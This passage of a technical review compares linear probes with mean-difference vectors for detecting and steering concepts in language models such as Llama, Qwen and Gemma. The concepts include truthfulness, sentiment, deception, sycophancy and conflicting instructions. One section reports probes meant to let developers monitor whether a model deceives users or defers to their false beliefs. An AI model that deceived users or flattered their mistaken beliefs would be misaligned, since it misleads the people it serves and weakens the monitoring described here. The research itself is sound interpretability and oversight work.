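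When Jørgensen and Hansen removed the output score from their procedure, steering got only modestly worse. This surprised them, because the procedure then selected features only by how well they detected a topic, and a feature can correlate with a topic without being able to produce it. Their result also seems to contradict AxBench, where choosing features by classification didn't improve steering at all.

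The two procedures measure different things, however. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and looked for its best feature, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched over all features and tags and kept the best-fitting pairs, which favours popular topics with a clean feature of their own. They also tuned the steering strength separately for every pair. Prompting scored higher with their tags than with Neuronpedia labels, so the tags were probably easier targets for any method. The mean difference might also have scored higher with the tags, but Jørgensen and Hansen didn't test it on them.

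*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares whole SAEs instead of single features. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between an SAE's interpretability and how well it steered was about 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for SAEs with few features active at a time and sometimes became negative as that number grew. But Jørgensen and Hansen found that the number of active features made little difference to steering once they had good labels.

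### Synthetic texts and an automatic judge

AxBench uses language models to write the examples and grade the answers, and both could distort the comparison. The prompt for the positive examples required the concept to be included "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". Answers with the concept may therefore be more forced, or stray further from the instruction, than answers without it. Steering with the mean difference could then make answers digress, which lowers the instruction rating. The forced writing could also make the concept easier to detect than in natural text, although the hard negatives guard against the simplest shortcuts.

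The judge's ratings are noisy. Wu and colleagues asked five people to rate 30 steered answers each. The correlation between the judge and the human raters was 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 among the humans. Random errors should largely average out over 500 concepts, so they can't easily explain why the mean difference scored more than twice as high as the probe. A consistent bias towards one method could explain it, but Jørgensen and Hansen saw no clear evidence of such a bias. They did find answers that matched the concept and still received a concept rating of 0, and in a small trial, Danish students were more generous than the judge on some ratings.

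A more basic problem is that most of the vectors steer badly. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports results when an AxBench score counts only if the fluency and instruction ratings reach a minimum. When that minimum was above 1.7 out of 2, there was no concept for which every method passed on all three models tested. At the lower minimums that left enough concepts to compare, the order of the methods stayed the same. So the ranking may be sound even though a user would be unhappy with most of the answers.

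Adding a vector can work much better than this. RePS, a later entry on Wu and colleagues' leaderboard, trains its intervention on preferences between answers and averages 0.720, three times the score of the mean difference. HyperSteer, which uses a separate network to generate a vector from a description of the concept, slightly beats prompting in the two settings listed for it. The mean difference steers better than the probe, but it is weak compared with these methods.

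### A retest with new data

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) retested the same methods at layer 20 of both Gemma models. A different language model wrote new training examples in pairs, with one answer that contained the concept and one that didn't for each instruction. This should remove some of the accidental differences between answers with the concept and answers without it. The results below are gains over the unsteered model on 50 concepts, so only the order of the methods can be compared with the AxBench scores.

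| Method | AxBench score, 2B | AxBench score, 9B | Gain in retest, 2B | Gain in retest, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.219 | 0.346 |
| Linear probe | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.086 | 0.212 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.449 | 0.576 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.074 | 0.079 |
| SAE feature, chosen by classification | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.059 | 0.068 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.844 | 1.028 |

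The mean difference again beat the probe on both models, and choosing SAE features by classification again did not improve steering. A control that computed a mean difference from randomly shuffled labels gained almost nothing, so the mean difference's effect depends on the concept and doesn't come only from disturbing the model.

Other parts of the ranking changed. The probe overtook both kinds of SAE feature. The supervised steering vector, which came last on AxBench, gained 0.359 on the smaller model and 0.057 on the larger. When the eight methods are ranked by these gains, the correlation with AxBench's detection scores rises from 0.29 to 0.48 for the smaller model and 0.55 for the larger. The low overall correlation is therefore less reliable than the comparison between the probe and the mean difference.

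On the larger model, the mean difference's lead over the probe shrank when the instructions were not in English. The directions came from English examples, and when Yang and colleagues gave instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the mean difference's average gain fell to 0.305 while the probe's rose to 0.260. On the smaller model, the mean difference kept a clear lead, with a gain of 0.101 against 0.032. All these experiments used the Gemma-2 family, so they provide little evidence about other models.

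### How long were the pushes?

The rule for setting the steering strength could also have made the probe steer worse. Wu and colleagues scaled each direction to length 1, then multiplied it by the concept's maximal activation (the highest score of any token along that direction) and by a multiplier that they varied. A direction along which hidden states vary little has a small maximal activation, so the model is pushed less far along it. If the maximum were 40 along the mean difference and 10 along the probe, the same multiplier would push the model four times as far along the mean difference.

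The retest suggests that this matters. Yang and colleagues tried multipliers from 0.2 to 5. The mean difference did best at 0.8 on the smaller model and 1.2 on the larger, while the probe did best at 3 and 5. Since 5 was the largest multiplier tested, larger ones might have improved the probe's score on the larger model. They would not have helped on the smaller model, where 4 and 5 did worse than 3. On that model, the mean difference gained more than twice as much as the probe, even though the range was wide enough for both.

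At their chosen strengths, however, the two directions also differed in how much they worsened the model's responses. On the larger model, the mean difference raised the average concept rating by 0.46 points and lowered the instruction rating by 0.38. The probe raised the concept rating by 0.23 and lowered the instruction rating by 0.15. Both reduced fluency by a similar amount. Prompting raised the concept rating by 1.08 and lowered the instruction and fluency ratings by only 0.04 each. The harmonic mean combines these gains and losses into one number, so it can't show which direction would raise the concept rating more if both worsened the responses equally in other respects.

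## Where between the two directions does each job work best?

AxBench and the earlier LLaMA studies compared a trained probe with the mean difference, but many other directions lie between the two. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of them for truthfulness and sentiment, comparing them at the same level of side effects. In each of their three models, the best direction for detecting a concept differed from the best direction for steering it. Steering worked best nearer to the mean difference, though usually not exactly at it.

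### From the discriminant to the mean difference

The Fisher discriminant multiplies the mean difference Δ by the inverse of the within-class covariance Σ. Sadeghi and Becker add a multiple of the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, before taking the inverse:

w = (Σ + λI)^(−1)Δ,

and then scale w to length 1. If λ is very large, λI swamps Σ and w points along the mean difference. If λ is small, the covariance dominates and w is a classifier.

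Up to an overall scale, the formula multiplies the mean difference's component along each principal axis of the scatter by λ/(e + λ), where e is the variance along that axis. This reduces the component to a tenth of its size on an axis with variance 9λ and leaves it unchanged on an axis with no variance. Raising λ therefore gradually restores the parts of the mean difference that lie along directions of large scatter.

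In the two-dimensional example, where the mean difference is (1, 0), both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.9, the directions are as follows:

| λ | Direction | Angle to the mean difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 42° | 0.95 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 24° | 0.87 |
| 10 | (1, −0.08) | 5° | 0.78 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.76 |

Here detection is best at λ = 0 because we know the covariance exactly. Sadeghi and Becker had to estimate it from fewer examples than a hidden state has dimensions. A tiny λ then favours directions that happen not to vary in the sample, so we expect the best classifier to have a somewhat larger λ.

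The same λ has very different effects in different models. The average variance per dimension, which Sadeghi and Becker call τ, is about 0.01 in their LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model. They therefore express λ as a multiple of τ. Setting λ = τ gives equal weight to the estimated covariance and to a covariance with the same total variance spread evenly over all directions. They tested 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, plus the mean difference.

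An appendix to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) argues that adding λI makes the discriminant and the mean difference strongly correlated, so that theorists can study one through the other. This fails if the scatter is extremely uneven. In Sadeghi and Becker's models, directions at the probe end of the range had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference (angles of 63 to 76 degrees), so the two are not interchangeable there.

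The range contains no trained logistic-regression probes, so the results carry over to such probes only as far as the discriminant resembles them.

### Why the side effect has to be equal

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, a method for checking whether a steering effect is specific to its concept, explain what an equal side effect controls for. For a small push along w with side effect K,

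effect ≈ √(2K) × (w·g) / √(w·(Fw)),

where g is the gradient of the behaviour and F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a small push in each direction changes the model's predictions. With K fixed, a direction scores well only if it moves the behaviour a lot relative to how much it disturbs the predictions.

Suppose two directions of length 1 both have w·g = 1, but the denominator is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. At equal length they steer equally well, but the second causes four times the divergence. To match the first direction's divergence, the researcher has to halve the second push, which also halves its effect.

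Sadeghi and Becker set the length of each push to a fraction of the hidden state's length and tried six fractions from 0.02 to 0.8. They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence on 200 Wikipedia sentences and interpolated between the tested strengths to find each direction's effect at a fixed divergence. They fixed it at the divergence that the mean difference causes at a fraction of 0.1. For Gemma, whose hidden states are much longer, they made all the fractions ten times smaller.

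The resulting budgets are small, at 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats. Changing the probabilities of two equally likely words to about 53% and 47% gives a divergence of 0.002 nats. A different budget could have favoured a different direction, so they also checked the effects at budgets from a quarter to four times the original. The best steering direction was at 3τ or beyond in every case, but it was the mean difference itself only once, for truthfulness in Qwen at the largest budget.

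### The experiment

Sadeghi and Becker read and steered Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma-3-12B-it, each at a layer a little before the middle that they had chosen in advance.

The truthfulness experiment used TruthfulQA, with 5,882 reference answers labelled true or false. Half of the questions were used to compute the directions and the other half to test them. The steering measure was the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false answer. Steering can raise this margin without changing which answer is more likely, so a large effect doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. Both halves also come from the same benchmark, so the directions may partly capture features specific to TruthfulQA.

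For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative. To test steering, they gave the model the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the log odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones, such as "terrible".

Scoring every token with the same directions and keeping the highest score, as AxBench does, lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 compared with scoring only the last token. Directions computed from all the tokens might have done better under that rule.

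Neighbouring directions often perform almost equally well, so for each job Sadeghi and Becker took all the directions within one standard error of the best. They decided beforehand that the claim would hold for a model and concept if the steering group lay further towards the mean difference than the detection group, even if the two groups overlapped somewhat.

### Detection and steering peak in different places

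The claim held in all six cases, and the two groups never overlapped:

| Concept and model | Best AUROC | Detection best at | Steering best at | Steering effect at λ = τ, relative to the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.960 | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 |
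| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 |

The mean difference itself detected the concepts much less well, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.89. The trade-off is clearer here than on LLaMA-2-13B or in AxBench, where the mean difference detected concepts about as well as a trained probe. One likely reason is that Sadeghi and Becker used a suitable λ and far more training texts than AxBench, with 1,000 reviews or nearly 3,000 answers.

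Gemma is the most extreme case. Its mean difference vector was not far above guessing as a classifier, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet steering with it clearly changed the model's behaviour. Anyone who ruled out poor classifiers before testing steering would have missed it.

These results may also apply to tuning a probe's ridge penalty for accuracy and then steering with its weights, as Gao and colleagues do. A stronger penalty acts much like a larger λ, so if the same pattern holds for trained probes, the penalty chosen for accuracy is much weaker than the one that steers best.

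### Truthfulness and sentiment

For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect when their side effects were equal. No direction in the range was clearly better than the mean difference. The largest gain was 9.6%, in Qwen, just below the 10% threshold that Sadeghi and Becker had set.

For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, with 99% to 111% of its effect, and directions between the two steered better still. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best λ on one half of the test reviews and measured its effect on the other half, so that a λ that did well by chance would not inflate the result. The effect was larger than the mean difference's by 31% in LLaMA, 56% in Qwen and 27% in Gemma.

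Such gains are possible even under Sadeghi and Becker's linear account, in which the behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. For example, a direction that has a cosine of 0.9 with the mean difference and allows a push 1.3 times as strong would have 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 times the effect. This happens when part of the mean difference disturbs neutral text without contributing much to the behaviour, and the intermediate direction leaves some of that part out.

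But the linear account underestimated the gains for sentiment. At 100τ, it predicted 1.12 times the mean difference's effect in LLaMA and 1.19 times in Qwen. The measured values were 1.29 and 1.51. Directions at right angles to the mean difference must therefore also influence sentiment in these models.

Luo and colleagues found independent evidence that the cosine matters. They steered Qwen3-14B with a mean difference vector, computed from pairs of texts, that was meant to make the model less likely to agree with a user's false claims. They then made 320 variants of the vector by randomly reversing the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. When side effects were held equal, the rank correlation between a variant's steering effect and its cosine with the original vector was 0.94. Only four variants steered better than the original, and all four had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.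 The side effect they allowed, about 0.1 nats, was far larger than the one allowed for truthfulness and sentiment, so the pattern also holds for stronger steering.

### What happens when the texts match

The contrast between sentiment and truthfulness depended largely on the choice of texts. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker had computed the directions from the first 120 words of each review, but steered on prompts of 24 words plus the phrase about the experience. For truthfulness, the main difference was an instruction at the start of the steering prompt. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the experiment with the same text format for both jobs.

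| Concept and model | Effect at λ = τ, original texts | Effect at λ = τ, matched texts | Best intermediate direction, original texts | Best intermediate direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
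| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With matched texts, the sentiment results look much more like the truthfulness results in the main experiment. The direction at λ = τ became a weak steering vector in all three models. The gain from an intermediate direction disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. All values are relative to the mean difference from the same texts.

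In LLaMA, part of the reason is that the mean difference itself improved, which left less room for an intermediate direction to do better. The mean difference from matched texts shifted the log odds by 1.04 with a side effect of 0.0008 nats, while the original shifted them by 0.85 with twice the side effect. The matched texts were also much shorter, which lowered the best AUROC by 0.014 to 0.025, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of matching.

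Gemma's truthfulness result is the main exception to the idea that a good probe steers worse than the mean difference. With matched texts, the direction at λ = τ had 1.3 times the mean difference's effect, mostly because the mean difference became weaker. Its effect on the answer margin fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats when Sadeghi and Becker removed the instruction.

Even there, steering peaked between 3τ and 10τ, and detection peaked between 0.3τ and τ. The peaks came in this order in all six cases with matched texts. How close the steering peak lies to the mean difference varies, and this determines whether the mean difference or the probe steers better.

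### Other layers and another way of steering

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the measurements at ten layers in each model, with a coarser set of six directions. The order held in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, though the two groups of best directions overlapped in four of those. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where steering with the mean difference didn't work at all.

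The results at other depths also show how differently the two jobs can depend on the layer. The table gives values for LLaMA, with detection at the best λ and steering with the mean difference:

| Layer of 32 | Truthfulness, AUROC | Truthfulness, steering effect | Sentiment, AUROC | Sentiment, steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
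| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 18 | 0.952 | 0.117 | 0.974 | 1.065 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

A probe could detect truthfulness almost as well at layer 28 as at layer 14, but steering at layer 28 had practically no effect. The steering effects are not strictly comparable because each layer had its own budget. However, the truthfulness budget was larger at layer 28, which makes the small effect there more striking. For sentiment, steering kept working up to the last layer tested.

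The advantage of an intermediate direction also varied with depth. For truthfulness, it had no clear advantage at the layers used in the main experiment, but it did at layers 16 and 18 of LLaMA and at most other layers of Qwen. At layer 20 of Qwen, a direction at 10τ raised the margin by 0.302 nats, compared with 0.125 for the mean difference. In two of Gemma's upper layers, the direction that did best on the first half of the test questions steered the model the wrong way on the second half. For sentiment, the advantage appeared at every layer where the mean difference worked, but these runs used the original, unmatched texts.

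In a further test, Sadeghi and Becker rotated the hidden state towards a direction instead of adding a vector to it. Rotation doesn't change the hidden state's length. A gate reduced the rotation or switched it off depending on the angle between the hidden state and the direction. For sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, the gate stayed mostly closed, and rotation couldn't produce the required side effect. In the other four cases, steering again peaked nearer to the mean difference than detection did.

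With rotation, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference on truthfulness by 73% in LLaMA and 40% in Qwen. These gains are hard to interpret because the gate opened wider on TruthfulQA than on the neutral sentences that set the budget. At 10τ it opened about twice as wide in LLaMA and four times as wide in Qwen. The gate was less biased this way for the mean difference, so the intermediate directions were applied more strongly to the TruthfulQA questions than the mean difference was.

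### How to carry a direction into another model

Two models may represent a concept similarly for detection but differently for steering. To test this, Sadeghi and Becker carried directions from each model into the other two. The hidden states of different models have different dimensions and different axes, so they fitted a linear map with a constant offset, which predicts model B's hidden state from model A's on the same text:

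h_B ≈ M h_A + b.

They also fitted a separate reverse map, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. They fitted both maps on 12,800 neutral texts without truth or sentiment labels.

A steering vector is a change in the hidden state. If model A's state changes by u, the predicted state of model B changes by Mu, since the offset cancels. A probe's weights w turn a state into a score. To apply them in model B, one first uses the reverse map to estimate what model A's state would have been:

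w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + constant.

The probe in model B therefore has the weights Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is the transpose of N (N with its rows and columns swapped).

Suppose model B stores the same two numbers as model A, except that the first is ten times larger. A push of (1, 1) in model A becomes (10, 1) in model B. A probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1), because the first weight must be ten times smaller to give the same score. The push and the probe have the same direction in model A, but they are about 79 degrees apart in model B.

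In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used the same two rules to move a sparse autoencoder between models of different sizes in one family. They moved its encoder, which detects features, with the reverse map and its decoder with the forward map. They also moved probes between two small Pythia models, and steering vectors meant to set the answer's language between two Gemma-2 models. The steering vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Because they tested probes and steering vectors on different models, we can't tell from their results which of the two transfers better.

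### Probes lost less than steering vectors

Sadeghi and Becker moved both between the same models. Three models form six ordered pairs, so testing two concepts gave twelve comparisons. They measured each moved direction's performance as a share of the performance of the target model's own direction. For a probe, this share is the moved direction's AUROC minus 0.5, divided by the AUROC of the target's own probe minus 0.5. If the moved direction has an AUROC of 0.89 and the target's own probe has 0.96, the share is 0.39/0.46, or 85%.

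Carried probes retained 81% to 91% in all twelve comparisons. Carried mean differences retained 44% to 93% of the target's own steering effect and did worse than the probe in eleven of the twelve comparisons.

But nine of the twelve comparisons are inconclusive by the rule Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance, which counted a share of at least 80% as strong and a share below 50% as weak. These nine were inconclusive mostly because steering retained between 50% and 80%. Only one comparison, truthfulness from LLaMA to Gemma, combined a strong probe result with a weak steering result. In two sentiment comparisons, both results were strong. The twelve comparisons also aren't independent, since they involve only three models and a peculiarity of one model affects eight of them.

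AUROC makes the probes' result look better than it is because, near its maximum of 1, it changes little even when a probe loses much of the separation between the classes. Sadeghi and Becker also measured the gap between the class averages in standard deviations. On this scale, the carried probes retained 65% to 79% of the separation and beat steering in nine comparisons instead of eleven, including all six for truthfulness. In a separate experiment on abstention, the probes also beat steering in all six comparisons for a third concept, whether a model lacks the answer to a question.

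Part of the steering loss may come from the maps. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance in hidden states on new neutral texts, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. So we can't tell how much of the loss reflects a real difference between the models.

The choice of rule mattered. When Sadeghi and Becker carried Gemma's mean difference into LLaMA and Qwen with the rule for steering vectors, it retained 62% to 81% of the effect of those models' own mean differences. With the rule for probes, it had almost no effect or a slight effect in the wrong direction. Using the steering rule for probes was just as harmful when Gemma was the target, and the carried probes retained at most 17%.

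A vector carried over from another model can also work without resembling the target model's own. For sentiment, the mean differences carried over from LLaMA and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own, yet they had about 70% of its steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that the carried vectors point away from the large part of Gemma's mean difference that has little to do with sentiment, but still agree with the rest.

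Gemma also stood out when Kim and Han (2026) compared models in a different way in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*. They described each mean difference by its cosines with a model's hidden states on 300 fixed prompts, which gives every model the same 300 coordinates. For ten concepts, including refusal, toxicity and sentiment, the average similarity was 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, but only 0.19 between Gemma and the other four. They tested the older Gemma-2, so the difference may be typical of the family. Gemma may represent these concepts differently, or its mean differences may just contain more unrelated variation, as Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest.

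## Does the pattern hold for deception, sycophancy and other behaviours?

Most comparisons so far concerned properties of a text, such as its truth, sentiment or topic. Developers who monitor a model also want to know what the model is doing, for example whether it is deceiving a user. Bajwa and Poesio tested three concepts of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: deception, sycophancy (deferring to a user's mistaken belief) and high-stakes awareness (recognising that a situation could have serious consequences). For deception and high-stakes awareness, logistic regression detected best on new kinds of data and the mean difference steered best, while the reverse was true for sycophancy.

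### Three behaviours, one set of methods

For deception, Bajwa and Poesio told the model to be either honest or deceptive, then gave it the same unfinished statement of fact as its reply in both cases. For high-stakes awareness, they used requests about everyday and dangerous situations. For sycophancy, the user, a professor, stated a belief, and the reply either echoed it or gave the correct answer. An echo counted as sycophantic only if the belief was false, and in 29% of the non-sycophantic replies, the model agreed with a user who was right.

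Each example contains many tokens, so a probe needs a rule for pooling them into one score. The simplest rules use only the last token or average over all tokens. With attention pooling, the probe learns how much weight to give each token. Bajwa and Poesio combined each of the two simple rules with both the mean difference and logistic regression. Attention pooling works only with a trained classifier, so it added one more probe, for a total of five. They steered with three of these: the mean difference and logistic-regression directions from averaged tokens, and the weights of the attention probe.

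To measure steering, they showed the model a transcript without the behaviour, altered the model's hidden states on it, and asked whether the assistant in the transcript had shown the behaviour, such as deception. The normalised indirect effect compares the model's resulting preference for YES over NO with the gap in that preference between transcripts with and without the behaviour. They set the step size with Marks and Tegmark's rule, which makes the push smaller the further a probe direction points from the mean difference.

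The table shows results on data unlike the training examples, with steering at twice the standard step and averaged tokens for the first two directions:

| Test data | AUROC, mean difference | AUROC, logistic regression | AUROC, attention probe | Steering, mean difference | Steering, logistic regression | Steering, attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, AI Liar | 0.992 | 0.974 | 0.989 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
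| Deception, Roleplaying | 0.654 | 0.706 | 0.657 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.755 | 1.34 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.802 | 0.825 | 0.861 | 0.40 | within 0.07 of 0 | 0.77 |

The pattern is clearest for high-stakes awareness. Logistic regression detected it better, by a margin larger than the uncertainty, but the mean difference had four times the steering effect. The detection result is weaker for deception. On the two test sets combined, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.722 and the mean difference 0.679, but their confidence intervals overlapped, and the mean difference did slightly better on one of them, AI Liar.

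AI Liar contains 27 pairs of examples. The assistant gives the same answer in both examples of a pair, and only the background information makes it honest or deceptive. The logistic-regression direction separated honest from deceptive examples almost perfectly, but steering with it had the opposite of the intended effect. Steering towards deception made the model less likely to call a transcript deceptive, and steering away made it more likely. The effects were small but changed steadily with steering strength, which random noise would be unlikely to produce. Belrose's theorem allows for such reversals, because only the mean difference is guaranteed to push every suitable linear predictor in the intended direction.

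The directions also differed in how much they reduced coherence. On the high-stakes conversations, a language model rated the coherence of steered replies from 1 to 10. At the double step, the mean difference lowered this rating from 6.2 to 3.9, while logistic regression lowered it only to 6.0. It is therefore fairer to compare the mean difference at the single step, where coherence was 5.8 and the steering effect was 0.72, with the other methods at the double step. Its effect was still more than twice that of logistic regression (0.32), but only slightly larger than that of the attention probe (0.68), which lost no coherence.

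### Why did sycophancy come out differently?

On the arithmetic questions, a mean difference taken from the last token detected sycophancy best, with an AUROC of 0.879 compared with 0.861 for the attention probe, but the attention probe steered best. These results are the opposite of the usual pattern, though Bajwa and Poesio suspect that this is partly due to the data and the pooling.

The replies followed a template, so when the professor claimed that Bishkek is in Germany, the sycophantic and candid replies differed only in the country named at the end. Averaging over the reply mixes this one informative word with many uninformative ones. The attention probe could learn which tokens to weight, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the echoed answer. The last-token direction, which was the mean difference that did best at detection, also came from close to the answer. Bajwa and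 Poesio never steered with it because, they reasoned, steering changes every token and this direction comes from only one.

If we compare only the two directions from averaged tokens, the reversal disappears. Logistic regression detected slightly better than the mean difference (0.825 against 0.802) but had practically no steering effect. At half the standard step, the mean difference also came close to the attention probe, with an effect of 0.22 on the arithmetic questions against 0.25, and it left the replies at least as coherent.

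It fell behind at larger steps. The effect swung to −0.92 and then back to 0.40, while coherence fell from 8.2 without steering to 4.2 and then to 1, the lowest possible rating. One likely reason is that Bajwa and Poesio steered at five consecutive layers. The shifts add up in the residual stream, so the total shift can be several times the distance between the class averages.

Bajwa and Poesio's choice of layers may have favoured the mean difference. They detected each behaviour at the layer where the mean difference had the highest AUROC in cross-validation, and steered at the five layers where the mean difference had the largest total effect. A logistic-regression direction might have steered better at other layers. They call this a mild bias. It makes the attention probe's success with sycophancy more notable, and the mean difference's success with the other two behaviours somewhat less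 notable.

### Does the model's own behaviour change?

Steering may change whether a model calls a transcript deceptive without making the model itself deceive. Bajwa and Poesio therefore also had the steered model write its own replies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 1 to 10. Each reported score is the average over 24 replies. They did not check Claude's ratings against those of human raters.

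Steering changed the model's replies much less than its judgements. On the high-stakes conversations, the mean-difference direction moved the model's judgement by more than the gap between the two kinds of transcript, but raised the rating of its replies only from 1.7 to 2.4. On the deception data, no direction changed the rating by more than 1.4 points.

There were two exceptions. The first was high-stakes requests like those in training, where the mean difference raised the rating from 4.1 to 7.5, while the two probe directions raised it to about 5.3. The second was sycophancy on the arithmetic questions, where a single step along the mean difference raised the rating from 1.0 to 9.4. The same step made the model less likely to call a transcript sycophantic. The attention probe, which moved the model's judgement most reliably, hardly affected its behaviour at any strength.

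Of the three directions, only the mean difference made the model sycophantic when measured by behaviour, and it did so at only one strength and in barely coherent replies. This is weak evidence for the mean difference, but it is a reason not to treat sycophancy as a firm counterexample to the pattern.

### A comparison that also removed the direction

A similar pattern appeared in 2023 for how pleasant a described situation is. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a blog post about Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared directions on pairs of sentences, such as one about forgetting a mask on a visit to a nursing home and one about forgetting it on a visit to a pet store. Logistic regression identified the more pleasant sentence in about 83% of pairs. The hidden state for "Love" minus the hidden state for "Hate", a direction that needed no training data, was right in about 78%, and random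 directions were right in about 60%.

To test steering, the researchers had the model continue each of 500 short story openings twice, steering it once towards pleasantness and once away from it. All directions had the same length at a given layer. A separate classifier then checked which continuation was more positive. Most directions worked, and they worked best in the middle layers, but in later layers the logistic regression direction did significantly worse than the others.

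The researchers suggested in the comments that logistic regression relied on spurious correlations, which help with classification but don't affect later layers. The result could also occur without such correlations, because cancelling unrelated variation can tilt a classifier's direction. In the middle layer they examined, the logistic-regression direction had low cosine similarity with every other direction, which fits both explanations.

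They also deleted each direction from the hidden states and trained a new classifier on what remained. Deleting the logistic-regression direction made almost no difference. Deleting the mean difference removed about as much information as LEACE, as Belrose and colleagues' theorem predicts. After the second deletion, the new classifier still did somewhat better than chance because they trained it on fresh examples, whose class averages differed slightly from those of the examples used for the deletion. When they reused the original examples, accuracy fell to about 50%.

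### Conflicting instructions

The best probe and steering directions can be even further apart than in the studies of truth. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models contradictory instructions, such as a system prompt (the developer's instructions) that requires JSON and a user message that requires plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system prompt in only 10% of such conflicts. The researchers used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer, to try to predict which instruction it would follow.

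They compared the mean difference, logistic regression and a Fisher discriminant with almost no regularisation. At their best layers, the three had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97. A classifier given only which instructions were in conflict and how the prompt phrased them, without any hidden states, reached 0.80. The mean difference was therefore barely more accurate than a guess based on the prompt, while the discriminant was much more accurate.

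The absolute cosine between the mean difference and the discriminant averaged 0.02 over the layers, close to the 0.01 expected for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. It averaged 0.07 between the mean difference and logistic regression, and 0.30 between logistic regression and the discriminant. The discriminant was much closer to the mean difference in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, perhaps partly because they regularised it more strongly.

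Balp-Straffon and colleagues then steered Llama-3.1-8B on four of the conflicts. They counted how often the model followed the system prompt, excluding broken text. The exclusion mattered because at one setting 98% of the answers were repetition loops.

| Direction at layer 12 | Share of answers obeying the system prompt |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.132 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.156 |
| Probe for a single conflict (four tested) | 0.11 to 0.26 |
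| Average of the four probes, same strength as the single probes | 0.395 |
| Average of the four probes, best strength | 0.530 |

The discriminant separated the two outcomes best at this layer, but steering with it had almost no effect beyond causing refusals and repetition. The direction that steered successfully was an average of logistic-regression probes. Balp-Straffon and colleagues never steered with the plain mean difference, so this is not evidence that the mean difference steers better.

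Averaging may have helped by cancelling what was specific to each conflict. Suppose each probe has a cosine of 0.5 with a shared direction that the later layers use, and the remaining parts of the four probes are orthogonal to each other. The average then has a cosine of 0.76 with the shared direction, so a steering vector of the same length moves the hidden state about 1.5 times as far along it. A pooled probe, trained on all the conflicts together, steered less well than the average, although the two pointed in similar directions. Balp-Straffon and colleagues attribute this to the conflicts with the largest differences between hidden states, which dominated the pooled probe.

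The improvement was also uneven. With each conflict tested in both arrangements, the best steering strength gave more than 65% obedience in six of the eight cases and almost none in the other two. Some of the successes were dubious. When the system prompt required the present tense and the user asked for the past tense, one steered answer switched to the future tense, and the automatic check accepted it.

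### When steering with the mean difference fails

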